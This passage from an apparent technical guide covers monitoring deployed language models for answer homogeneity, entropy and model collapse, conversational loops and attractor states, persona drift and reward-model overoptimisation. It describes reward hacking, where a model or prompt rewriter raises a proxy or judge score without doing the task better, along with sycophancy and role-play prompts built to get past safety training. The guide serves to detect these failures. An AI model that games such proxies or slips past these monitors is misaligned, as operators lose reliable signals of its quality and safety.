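In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended queries from a large collection of real users' chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from every model, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The average similarity among a model's answers to the same query was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models returned the same sentence word for word when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.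 An operator who uses a second model as the baseline for variety may therefore miss a pattern that both models share.

Comparing these figures with the similarity of randomly paired answers, which Jiang and colleagues put at 0.1 to 0.2, makes the excess look much larger than it is, because most random pairs answer different questions. Jiang and colleagues themselves say that this reference is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from the same models' answers to the same prompts. They separated the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label each answer's main idea. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is still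 about two to three times the stricter baseline.

Newer models still give repetitive answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 of them, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, for metaphors on twelve topics, and answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805.

They also had a language model record what each of the 750 metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups in their data, rivers and weavers, but in the answers they shared for the re-analysis, rivers appeared in 90 per cent and weaving in 3 per cent. The effective number of comparisons in the newer data was 6.23, but 132 of the answers were lists of several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86. A monitor needs a rule for answers that offer several options, because an update that makes the model write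 more lists would raise the effective number even if the most common comparison stayed the same.

Time was the least varied of the twelve topics by average similarity within a model, but one of the most varied by effective rank and participation ratio. Most of the answers cluster around the image of a river, and the small differences between them point in many directions. Effective rank is calculated after subtracting the average answer, so it counts those directions however small the differences are. The Vendi score is calculated without that subtraction, so it stays low for a tight cluster.

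Changing the prompt can also shift these measures more than it changes the variety of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of each model's answers rose by 66 per cent on average. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant, and the labelling model left many more answers unclassified. If an operator edits the system prompt, the old baseline no longer applies.

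Neither study of the hivemind effect has a human baseline for the same prompts. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that often does so may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers online in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of them. An operator can still detect changes since launch without human answers.

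### Entropy collapse in models that keep training

A model that goes on learning from rewards after release can lose variety even if every good answer earns the same reward. Suppose it gives one correct answer with a probability of 0.6, a different correct answer with 0.2 and a wrong answer with 0.2. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. The standard gradient method changes each answer's score (the logarithm of its unscaled probability) in proportion to

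$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. For the three answers this comes to +0.12, +0.04 and −0.16. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 0.641, 0.197 and 0.162. The second correct answer has become slightly rarer although it earns full reward, because the first one gets a bigger push simply for being more common. The entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and the first answer keeps gaining on the second for as long as any wrong answers remain.

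Engineers call a steep fall of this kind entropy collapse. A narrower range of answers can come with better results on the first few attempts, as in the Tülu model described earlier, but it limits further learning. Methods that compare several answers to the same prompt learn from differences in the answers' rewards, so they can't learn from a prompt if all the answers are the same.

An operator that keeps training a deployed model can record token entropy and reward after every update, using fixed prompts and a fixed temperature. On closed questions, falling entropy with rising reward is the intended result of training. On open questions, the operator should check whether acceptable answers are disappearing. A minimum entropy level alone cannot serve as the alarm threshold, because the right level depends on how many good answers a question has.

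### Variety across successive models

Model collapse can start with bad luck in sampling. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare kind of account, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 per cent chance of containing no mention of it. A new model trained only on that sample cannot learn about that kind of account, and neither can later models trained only on its outputs. Low temperature and a small top-p speed up the loss by keeping unlikely words out of the training data.

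*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tracks this loss through the embeddings of a model's answers, so its method needs only text. It multiplies each embedding vector by its own transpose, adds up the resulting matrices, and takes the natural logarithm of the total's determinant, which equals the sum of the logarithms of its eigenvalues. When one eigenvalue shrinks to a thousandth of its value, this measure falls by 6.9, whether the eigenvalue was large or small. Effective rank would hardly change if the eigenvalue was small to begin with.

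The operator usually embeds only a sample of the answers. If G_A is the matrix for that sample, then

$$\det G_A \;\le\; \det G \;\le\; \prod_i \left(\lambda_i(G_A) + \beta\right),$$

where β is the largest eigenvalue of the part left out. The bounds hold because extra answers can only raise the eigenvalues, and by no more than β. Since β is unknown, Gu and colleagues replace it with the most it could be, which is the number of missing answers times the maximum squared length of a vector. This makes the upper bound safe but very loose. With 1,000 missing answers and vectors of length one, it adds 1,000 to every eigenvalue, including those that are close to zero.

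Their second measure assumes that the sample is representative:

$$\log\det(G_A + \delta I) - m \log n_A .$$

Here n_A is the number of answers in the sample, m is the number of entries in each vector, and δ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The subtraction removes the growth that comes from having more answers. The sample must contain more than m answers. Its size determines the precision, regardless of how many answers the service produces in total.

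Gu and colleagues tested both measures on a language model with 125 million parameters. In each of 50 generations, the model continued 1,000 short passages of technical documentation, and they trained the next model only on those continuations. Training started from the original weights every generation in one experiment and from the previous model's weights in the other.

The second measure fell by 151 in the first experiment and by 1,537 in the other. Averaged over the 384 directions, this means that a typical eigenvalue shrank by about a third in the first experiment and to about 2 per cent of its original value in the other. The fall was uneven. With inherited weights, the measure went from −1,323 to −305 and back to −1,285 in three successive generations, so one good reading would not have justified cancelling an alert.

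The upper-bound measure did badly with inherited weights. It stayed near zero for 18 generations, jumped to +1,921 in the next, and ended at −2.4, so in practice the second measure detected the collapse. Gu and colleagues present the gap between the two measures as an early sign of collapse, but their experiment used only one small model and one subject, which is too little to show how often that sign would be right.

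Simpler text measures also detected the damage. Distinct-2 barely separated the two cases, falling from 0.73 to 0.33 when the weights were reset and from 0.72 to 0.25 when they were inherited. The sum of the squared shares of all phrases separated them much better. Its reciprocal, an effective number of phrases, fell from about 10,000 to 75 with reset weights and to 10 with inherited weights. Gu and colleagues report that their measure fell before this repetition became severe, but the sum of squared shares needs no embedding model and is easier to explain to the people who must act on it.

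*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, by Xie and Hu (2026), proposes a routine for teams that train successive models partly on synthetic text. After each round, the team would measure how well the model covers rare cases, the entropy and distinct n-grams of its text, and how quickly its error falls as the training data grows. Each measure would have an amber and a red threshold based on its normal variation. If a measure reached red, the team would lower the share of synthetic data, raise the temperature, add human data and return to the last stable version.

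Xie and Hu do not test the thresholds or the response. One of the steps, raising the temperature, would immediately increase entropy and distinct n-grams, so the alarm could clear while the model still lacks the rare cases. The team would need to keep measuring at the original temperature. A loss of rare cases is harder to hide if the team lists those cases in advance. The bank could keep 200 questions about unusual matters, such as the account of a customer who has died, and count how many each new version answers correctly.

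### Word-frequency curves

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, propose a cheaper signal. They count how often each token appears in a body of output, rank the tokens from most to least common, and fit the curve

$$f(r) = \frac{C}{(r+q)^s}$$

to the frequency f at rank r. The parameter q flattens the curve at the common end, and s sets how fast it falls towards the rare end. They fitted it to the output of six models on news, biomedical, legal, programming and social media text. It fitted well nearly everywhere, and q for a model's combined output ranged from 1.63 to 3.69, with an uncertainty of no more than about 0.1.

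They suggest that operators could refit the curve to recent outputs and investigate when it moves. Mode collapse might flatten the rare end, and training on too narrow a set of texts might shift q. They call this link between failures and changes in the curve a hypothesis that needs testing before anyone relies on it.

A change of subject could cause false alarms. In Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin's results, the subject of the text moved the curve more than the choice of model did, so if a bank's customers suddenly asked about tax instead of cards, the curve could shift even if the model was working normally. Testing the model on fixed prompts would avoid this. A well-fitting curve is also weak evidence of variety, because ten copies of one answer have the same relative word frequencies as a single copy. The method looks more promising for detecting when a provider has swapped the model without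 saying so, since the differences between models were much larger than the uncertainty in the fit. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin have not yet measured how often such a test would miss a swap or raise a false alarm.

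## Detecting loops and attractor states in conversations and agent runs

A model can give varied answers to a hundred customers and still start repeating itself in one long conversation. To detect this, a monitor has to compare each turn with earlier turns of the same conversation, or each of an agent's actions with its earlier ones.

If someone types any number into a pocket calculator and keeps pressing the cosine key (with angles in radians), the display approaches 0.739 and stays there. That number is a fixed point, a value that the operation leaves unchanged. It is also an attractor, because repeating the operation from other starting numbers leads to it too. Its basin of attraction, the set of starting values that lead to it, contains every number.

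Pressing a calculator's sign-change key repeatedly produces a cycle, such as 5, −5, 5, −5. This cycle is not an attractor, because if someone adds 1 when the display shows 5, the calculator then alternates between 6 and −6 instead of returning to 5. A conversation can also repeat itself without being in an attractor, so a monitor needs one test for repetition and another for whether the conversation returns to the same pattern after being disturbed.

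Language models fit these definitions only loosely. A model's input is the whole conversation so far, which grows with every turn, so no state recurs exactly. Random sampling adds variation. In practice, a monitor treats two turns as the same state if their similarity is above a chosen threshold.

### Comparing each turn with several earlier ones

The test for repetition starts by turning each message into a vector with a fixed copy of an embedding model. If eₜ is the vector for turn t, the monitor computes

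$$s_k(t) = \cos(e_t,\, e_{t-k})$$

for several values of k, the lag. Lag 1 compares a turn with the one just before it, and lag 2 with the one before that.

Suppose the bank's assistant is discussing a refund with a shop's assistant. The shop's assistant writes "Please send the reference number", and the bank's replies "I will send it once you confirm the amount". Each keeps repeating its message, so the exchange runs A-B-A-B. If the similarity between A and B is 0.4, a monitor that compares only consecutive turns reads 0.4 every time, which may be normal for a healthy conversation. Comparing each turn with the one two turns earlier (lag 2) gives 1.0, because the messages are identical.

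| Sequence of turns | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A A A | High | High | High | High |
| A B A B A B | Low | High | Low | High |
| A B C A B C | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Gradual change of subject | High | Lower | Lower still | Lowest |

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites experiments by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which repeated paraphrasing of a text settled into stable two-step cycles.

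Each lag needs its own baseline. In a conversation between two speakers, even lags compare a speaker with itself, so they give higher readings than odd lags when nothing is wrong. Using several lags also raises the number of false alarms. If each of ten lags has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, up to 10 per cent of checks on healthy conversations will raise at least one alarm. An engineer can avoid this by scaling each reading against the baseline for its lag and setting one threshold for the highest of the ten scaled readings.

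A single match is weak evidence of a loop, because people also repeat themselves. The monitor could wait until the similarity has stayed high for two full cycles. In the refund example, that takes four matches at lag 2. The first comes at the third turn of the loop and the fourth at the sixth, so the alarm would go off after six turns.

Messages can also stay similar because the task calls for it. An assistant that processes 200 invoices may write nearly the same message 200 times, and changing the invoice number barely changes the embedding. To distinguish this from a loop, the monitor needs evidence of progress, such as the number of invoices left.

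Embeddings can also miss important differences. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* analysed debates in which Grok 4.1's replies as supporter and as opposer became similar in embedding space while their stances stayed apart. High similarity in those debates means that the two sides wrote in a similar way, not that they agreed.

### Disturbing the conversation to see whether it returns

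After an alarm, an engineer can test for an attractor on copies of the conversation, without experimenting on a customer. The engineer lets one set of copies continue undisturbed and inserts a message on a new subject into a second set. A third set of new conversations starts with the inserted message. Each set needs repeats, perhaps twenty, because sampling makes every continuation different. The engineer also has to decide beforehand how close to the old pattern counts as a return, and within how many turns.

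If 18 of the 20 disturbed copies return to the deadlock over the reference number, and only 2 of the 20 new conversations reach it, the history keeps the conversation there, and deleting it should help. If 18 of the new conversations also reach the deadlock, the model goes there with or without that history, and deleting it would help for only a few turns. If the disturbed copies carry on with the new subject, the conversation was repeating itself but was not in an attractor. It also helps to record the number of turns before a return, since a slowing recovery can itself be a warning sign.

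### Cheaper checks on text and tool calls

Some loops are easy to find without embeddings. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) classed a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. This rule is simple to compute, but it takes longer to detect a loop when the repeated passage is longer. A ten-token phrase repeated back to back meets the rule after about 220 tokens, while a 500-token paragraph needs about 9,500.

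The rule would miss most loops between two speakers. In a 30-turn conversation that alternates between two messages, each message appears only 15 times. A live monitor could use a lower count, but would then have to ignore text that is supposed to recur, such as a legal notice at the end of every reply.

Another check is the compression ratio, the size of a text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. These programs replace a repeated passage with a short reference to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. Gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 English words, so it cannot detect longer cycles. Tables and code also compress well when nothing is wrong, so the baseline should come from text of the same kind and length.

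Both checks rely on wording, so they miss loops that repeat the same meaning in different words. For example, two copies of a model may say goodbye for ten turns, mentioning a harbour in one farewell and a guiding star in the next. Comparing embeddings is more likely to catch these loops.

For agents, the best low-compute sign of a loop is a repeated tool call with an unchanged result. The monitor records the tool, its arguments and its output, and counts how often all three recur together. A coding agent that edits a file and reruns the tests issues the same command many times, but the output changes as it fixes the code. The monitor should remove timestamps and request numbers before comparing outputs, or two identical failures will look different. Polling a long job also returns the same result repeatedly, so those calls need a separate limit based on how long the job normally takes.

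An agent can also get stuck applying a change, seeing a test fail, reverting the change and then applying it again. The engineer can catch this by computing a hash of the project's files after every edit. A hash is a short code calculated from the files' contents, and identical files always give the same one. If the hash matches one from several edits ago, the files are back in their earlier state, even if the agent used different commands.

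### Why reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and all nine looped at low temperature. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, the smallest model in one family looped in 76 per cent of its responses and the largest in 37 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, looped in 30 per cent of responses, compared with 4 per cent for its teacher. Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning, because a small model that had accurately learned its teacher's behaviour would not loop so much more often.

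One way in which such errors could cause loops involves a hard choice next to an easy one. Suppose that at a certain point the teacher takes the correct next step 70 per cent of the time and restates a known fact the other 30 per cent. The student learns to restate facts, but cannot tell which of five possible steps is the correct one. It therefore spreads the 70 per cent evenly over all five, giving each 14 per cent. Restating the fact is now the likeliest single choice, so at a temperature of zero the student picks it every time. In general, if the easy action has probability p and the student confuses n hard ones, each hard action gets

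$$\frac{1-p}{n},$$

and the easy action wins whenever p is larger than that.

A higher temperature lets the student take the other steps, but the student still cannot identify the correct one. This fits the results on real models, where a higher temperature removed most loops but small models still produced longer responses than their teachers.

Loops can also arise without a hard choice. When several actions are equally good, small learning errors favour one of them, and the model tends to favour the same one in similar situations. Repetition also reinforces itself, because a model assigns a higher probability to continuing a pattern each time the pattern appears in its context. Pipis and colleagues demonstrated the two learning errors in small models trained on a path-finding puzzle, so how much each contributes to loops in large models is still uncertain.

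OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 per cent of its attempts at hard problems and 13 per cent at easy ones, so a daily monitoring test with easy questions would underestimate how often the model loops. Lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent may also make loops more common.

In one of the traces Pipis and colleagues examined, the model kept deriving the same fact before it began to repeat one statement word for word. In another, it made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and started again several times. The rule about 30-token sequences can miss such loops until the wording repeats. Comparing the embeddings of successive paragraphs could reveal them earlier, although no experiment here measures how much earlier.

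### What models do when they talk to themselves

Connecting a model to a copy of itself is a quick way to look for attractors. In one informal set of tests, two copies talked for 30 turns from each of five vague opening prompts, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to turn the conversation to designing frameworks and procedures. In one conversation, they started by discussing climbing and ended up sending each other the same sentence about how gyms grade their routes.

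The experimenter then told GPT-5.2 not to design protocols, frameworks or decision trees. The next conversation started normally, but by turn 22 it contained a branching decision procedure. This resembles a return to an attractor after a disturbance, although the evidence is a single conversation. In three further runs, the opening prompt also named climbing as the subject, and the conversations stayed on climbing but became increasingly technical.

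The set-up of such a test can affect the result. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, wyatt_walls, pointed out that the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the start as if they knew they were both AI systems. This suggested to the commenter that the experimenter had used a different system prompt from the one reported. Telling the copies that they are both AI systems could steer them towards talking about AI.

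Anthropic has run larger tests of this kind and describes them in its system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a second-hand summary of that part of the card, the company ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models, with varied wordings of the opening instruction. These are the summary's approximate figures for the most notable end states:

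| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and emoji | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular discussion of being unable to finish | 55% |

The affirmations disappeared starting with the 4.5 models, so a monitor built to detect them would have missed the other loops those and later models developed. Repetition at several lags is a more general signal because it doesn't depend on what the copies repeat.

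If 200 conversations are independent, a share of 55 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The rule for labelling an end state can affect the measured share more than this sampling error does. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* says that Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described a progression from philosophy through gratitude to symbols in more than 90 per cent of self-conversations. In the later tests, consciousness was the same model's most common topic, at about 35 per cent of conversations. The two figures don't conflict because they measure different things, but either could be reported as the main rate for the same attractor.

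Researchers who name the end states after reading the transcripts can find a category for almost any group of similar endings. A stricter test would be to write down the labelling rule, apply it to new conversations, and check whether two people working separately assign the same labels. The experimental design may also contribute to Mythos Preview's end state, a circular discussion about being unable to finish. If the software keeps asking for another message until turn 30, two copies that have finished talking cannot stop, so that discussion would accurately describe their situation.

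Vague instructions probably make attractors more common. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez and colleagues passed texts along chains of models and found stronger attraction when the instructions were more open-ended. A bank's assistant with a specific task may therefore reach attractors less often than two copies of a model with no task.

A probe can also create the pattern it is supposed to detect. Bricknell's *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026) sent DeepSeek v3 1,000 long conversations from a public data set, each followed by a request to "deeply feel into" whichever part was "most alive". The answers fell into five clusters, and the subject of the conversation strongly influenced which one. For example, about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one cluster consisted of sensual language.

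A commenter replied that the probe was "doing a lot of work" and suggested repeating the experiment with a very different question. If the clusters disappeared, they would reflect the combination of conversation and question, not states of the model. A more basic limitation is that each conversation produced only one answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would stay in a cluster or return to it. A monitor can avoid the problem with the probe by measuring the turns the model writes anyway.

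### Endpoints and influence in debates

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, by Ko and Geiping, gave models a more specific task. Seven models debated copies of themselves and one another for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics, such as free college tuition. An eighth, Claude Opus, talked only to itself, for ten turns.

Ko and Geiping claim that each model has its own end region, and as evidence they report a score that was above 1 for every model. The score is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the first model's endpoints around their centre. It can never be below 1, however much the regions overlap, because the average squared distance between two sets of points always includes the spread of the first set.

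The appendix reports a version without that built-in 1, and that version is below 1 for four of the eight models. For Nemotron, the average squared distance from its own endpoints to their centre was 0.37, while Gemini Flash's endpoints were on average 0.19 from the same point. The endpoints of those four models therefore vary with the topic by more than this distance to the nearest other model. The regions may still differ in direction. A better test would be whether a classifier can identify the model from its endpoints on new topics.

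According to the study's conference abstract, endpoints depend more on the model than on the topic. But before the analysis, Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average vector from every reply on that topic. This removes most of the differences between topics, so the remaining data cannot show whether the topic or the model matters more.

A simple attractor would also draw debates on different topics towards one region, so their replies should become more alike. This happened for three of the eight models. For the other five, the last replies on different topics were further apart than the first ones.

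The evidence that models influence each other is stronger. Let s_A and s_B be the endpoints of models A and B when each talks to itself about a topic, and let m be A's endpoint when it debates B on that topic. The pull on A is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means A has not moved towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means it has moved the full distance in that direction. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with an average of 0.67, and Claude Haiku least, with 0.27. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more often when debating Claude Haiku than when talking to themselves.

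Across 17 pairings, the two models' endpoints were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each model talked to a copy of itself. Averaging over topics before measuring the distance would have raised that figure to 44 per cent and, in 7 of the 17 pairs, changed which model appeared to influence the other more. Operators who monitor pairs of agents should therefore compare the two agents on each task, then average the results. They also need a separate baseline for each pairing, because a model's behaviour with a copy of itself doesn't predict where it will end up with a different partner.

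### Whether a past answer keeps the next one in place

A conversation can also get stuck in one kind of behaviour without repeating any text. An assistant that has refused one request may keep refusing later ones that it would otherwise have answered. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured this persistence for refusals, for false answers, and for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). They labelled each answer by whether it showed the behaviour (+) or not (−), and treated the sequence as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. Their measure is the trace of the table of transition probabilities:

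$$P(+\mid +) + P(-\mid -) = 1 + \big[P(+\mid +) - P(+\mid -)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the difference that the previous response makes. If the previous response makes no difference, the trace is 1. On one set of requests designed to test refusals, three open-weight models refused 90 per cent of the time after a refusal and 33 per cent after an answer, which gives a trace of 1.57. For false answers to factual questions, the trace was only about 1.12.

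The order of the questions could explain much of this. Simhi and colleagues ordered them so that each resembled the one before, and a model that refuses one harmful request should refuse a similar one. When they shuffled the questions, the persistence became much weaker. They interpret this as evidence that a coherent conversation keeps the behaviour going, but the result would be the same if similar questions called for similar answers.

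To separate the two explanations, Simhi and colleagues also compared one model's answers to the same question after different previous answers. For this model, Llama 3.1, the trace was 1.17 on the refusal set described above and 1.05 on the other set, compared with averages of 1.57 and 1.59 in the main experiment. The previous answer seems to have some effect, but much of the original persistence probably came from the questions. The comparison is rough because the main figures average three models and the follow-up used a much smaller pool of questions.

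For their second measure, Simhi and colleagues averaged the model's activation vectors at the start of answers with the behaviour, did the same for answers without it, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusals, and between 6 and 14 degrees for false answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and data set, larger angles went with higher traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78. When a model switched between the two kinds of answer, its vector rotated by an average of only 77 per cent of the angle. Simhi and colleagues call this geometric trapping, because the vector seems to retain part of the earlier state.

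When the questions were shuffled, the angles stayed about the same but the persistence largely disappeared, so a large angle alone does not keep a model in one state. It may mean only that the model represents refusing and answering very differently. A simpler possible explanation for the incomplete rotation is that models switch mainly on borderline questions, whose vectors could lie between the two averages anyway.

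An operator can compute the trace from text alone, but should compare it with a control. For example, if the assistant refuses a request late in a conversation, the monitor can send the same request in a new conversation. If the assistant refuses both times, the refusal is probably appropriate to the request. If it refuses only in the long conversation, that suggests the history caused the refusal. Some requests don't make sense without their context, so the operator may have to add a short, neutral summary of the earlier conversation.

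### Following a model's persona through its activations

An operator that can read activations can also track whether a model is moving away from its usual manner. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) collected activations from three open-weight models as they played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and as they answered the same questions as the default assistant. Subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant gives a direction v. For each later reply, a monitor averages the activations over all tokens to get a vector h, then computes the projection h·v. A lower value means the model is further from its default manner.

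Lu and colleagues tracked this projection through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another language model played the user. The projection stayed close to the normal range in conversations about coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI.

Most of the movement follows what the user writes, although it looks like an attractor. An embedding of the latest user message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell along the direction, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. If the conversation history had held the model in place, the latest message should have predicted its position less well. This does not fully separate the two influences, because the user's message also depends on the earlier conversation.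 Sending the same message at turn 2 and at turn 15 would be a more direct test.

A low projection is also an imperfect sign of harm. After role-play prompts, the correlation between projection and the rate of harmful answers in the next turn had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52. An angel persona and a demon persona were about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

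Lu and colleagues also used the projection to correct the model while it was running. Whenever the value fell below a minimum, they added just enough of v to bring it back up. This reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts designed to get past the model's safety training by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering its performance on four other tests. They set the minimum close to the average value for ordinary assistant replies. This minimum would be useless as an alarm threshold, because roughly half of normal replies would fall below it.

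An alarm needs a much lower threshold, based on the service's own conversations and set separately for each kind. The bank's assistant may move away from its default manner when a customer writes about a death in the family, even if its replies are appropriate, so a threshold based on conversations about card payments would cause false alarms.

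## Detecting runaway optimisation

A bank wants its assistant to solve customers' problems, but it cannot check this for every conversation. It might instead count the customers who do not write again within a week. That count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The proxy usually works because customers rarely write again once the assistant has solved their problem. But customers who have given up don't write again either. If the bank starts choosing prompts or models by the count, it will also favour whatever makes customers give up, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

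### How far optimisation can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when optimising a proxy starts to do harm. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model (a model that scores answers) instead of human judges. They treated its scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

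They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before the optimisation and π(y) its probability afterwards. KL is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection it is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

so it grows slowly with the number of candidates. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward relative to the starting model followed the curve

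$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true reward peaks at d = 2.5 and is back to zero at d = 5:

| Candidates (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| About 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

On this curve, 16 candidates give 79 per cent of the largest possible gain. With 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, the gain is only 7 per cent below its peak, a drop that would be hard to notice. Smaller reward models had a larger β, so the gain peaks at fewer candidates when the proxy is weak.

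For quality to fall, the proxy has to overrate a kind of answer that optimisation makes common. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If each score were the true quality plus an independent error, and both were normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the score would be real, so the gap between score and quality would keep widening but quality would never fall.

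Best-of-n selection can quickly make such answers common. Suppose the proxy is misleading only about the 5 per cent of answers that it scores highest. The selected answer comes from that group 40 per cent of the time with ten candidates, and 92 per cent of the time with fifty. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) simulated a proxy with this fault in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. With about fifty or more candidates, a gentler rule that sometimes passes over the top-scoring answer earned about 10 per cent more true reward than plain best-of-n. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew.

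Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. This is weaker than their claim that the rise and fall is inevitable, because the reward could also rise throughout or fall from the start. An operator can still infer from the theorem that once quality has risen and begun to fall, adding more candidates will not bring it back.

Reinforcement learning follows a different curve from best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), and uses far more KL to reach the same proxy score, so a KL limit for one method can't be used to set a limit for the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove over-optimisation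 in those methods, and may have made it worse.

The amount of data behind the proxy also matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward,

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the KL limit, M the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, σ the spread of the true reward, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL.

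In the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 answers per prompt, the peak true reward grew roughly as the square root of log M. A straight line and the square root of M fitted much worse, but log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. These fits describe the height of the peak but not how much optimisation it took to reach it, so the advice on setting K still rests on the theory.

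### What an operator can measure after release

Optimisation can continue after release even if nobody changes the weights. A service may use best-of-n selection, or a program may rewrite prompts to raise a judge's score, as happened with the deleted tax rules. Some companies also keep training their models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on signals from live users and warns that reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better) is especially acute in this kind of training. In one comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent. That share would also rise if the model attempted fewer difficult edits, so it needs to be tracked alongside another measure, such as the share of requests that end in a working change.

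The KL divergence is of limited use as an alarm. For best-of-n it depends only on n, which the operator already knows. For a new prompt or a retrained model, the operator can estimate the divergence by sampling replies from the new version and averaging the log ratio of their probabilities under the new and old versions, but this requires token probabilities. The estimate measures how much the behaviour has changed but not whether the change was good. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out, KL treats all deviations alike, so a switch to British spelling could raise it as much as a habit of promising refunds.

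A more direct signal is a proxy score that rises while an independent measure falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports this pattern in a training run on medical questions, where the proxy score came from checklists. A separate quality score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between the two scores widened by 15 percentage points, but only about three of those points came from the fall in quality, and the rest came from the rise in the proxy.

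Detecting a fall that small requires a large sample. If each answer is graded pass or fail, the operator needs about 1,850 graded answers at each date before a three-point fall is twice its standard error. In the same study's science run, quality fell by 22 points, and about 40 answers at each date would be enough to detect that.

The size of the gap also depends on the units of the two scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both scores separately and comparing any gap with its value before optimisation. It also warns that a system may exploit the proxy from the beginning, or raise the proxy score while quality stays level, so waiting for quality to fall would miss some cases.

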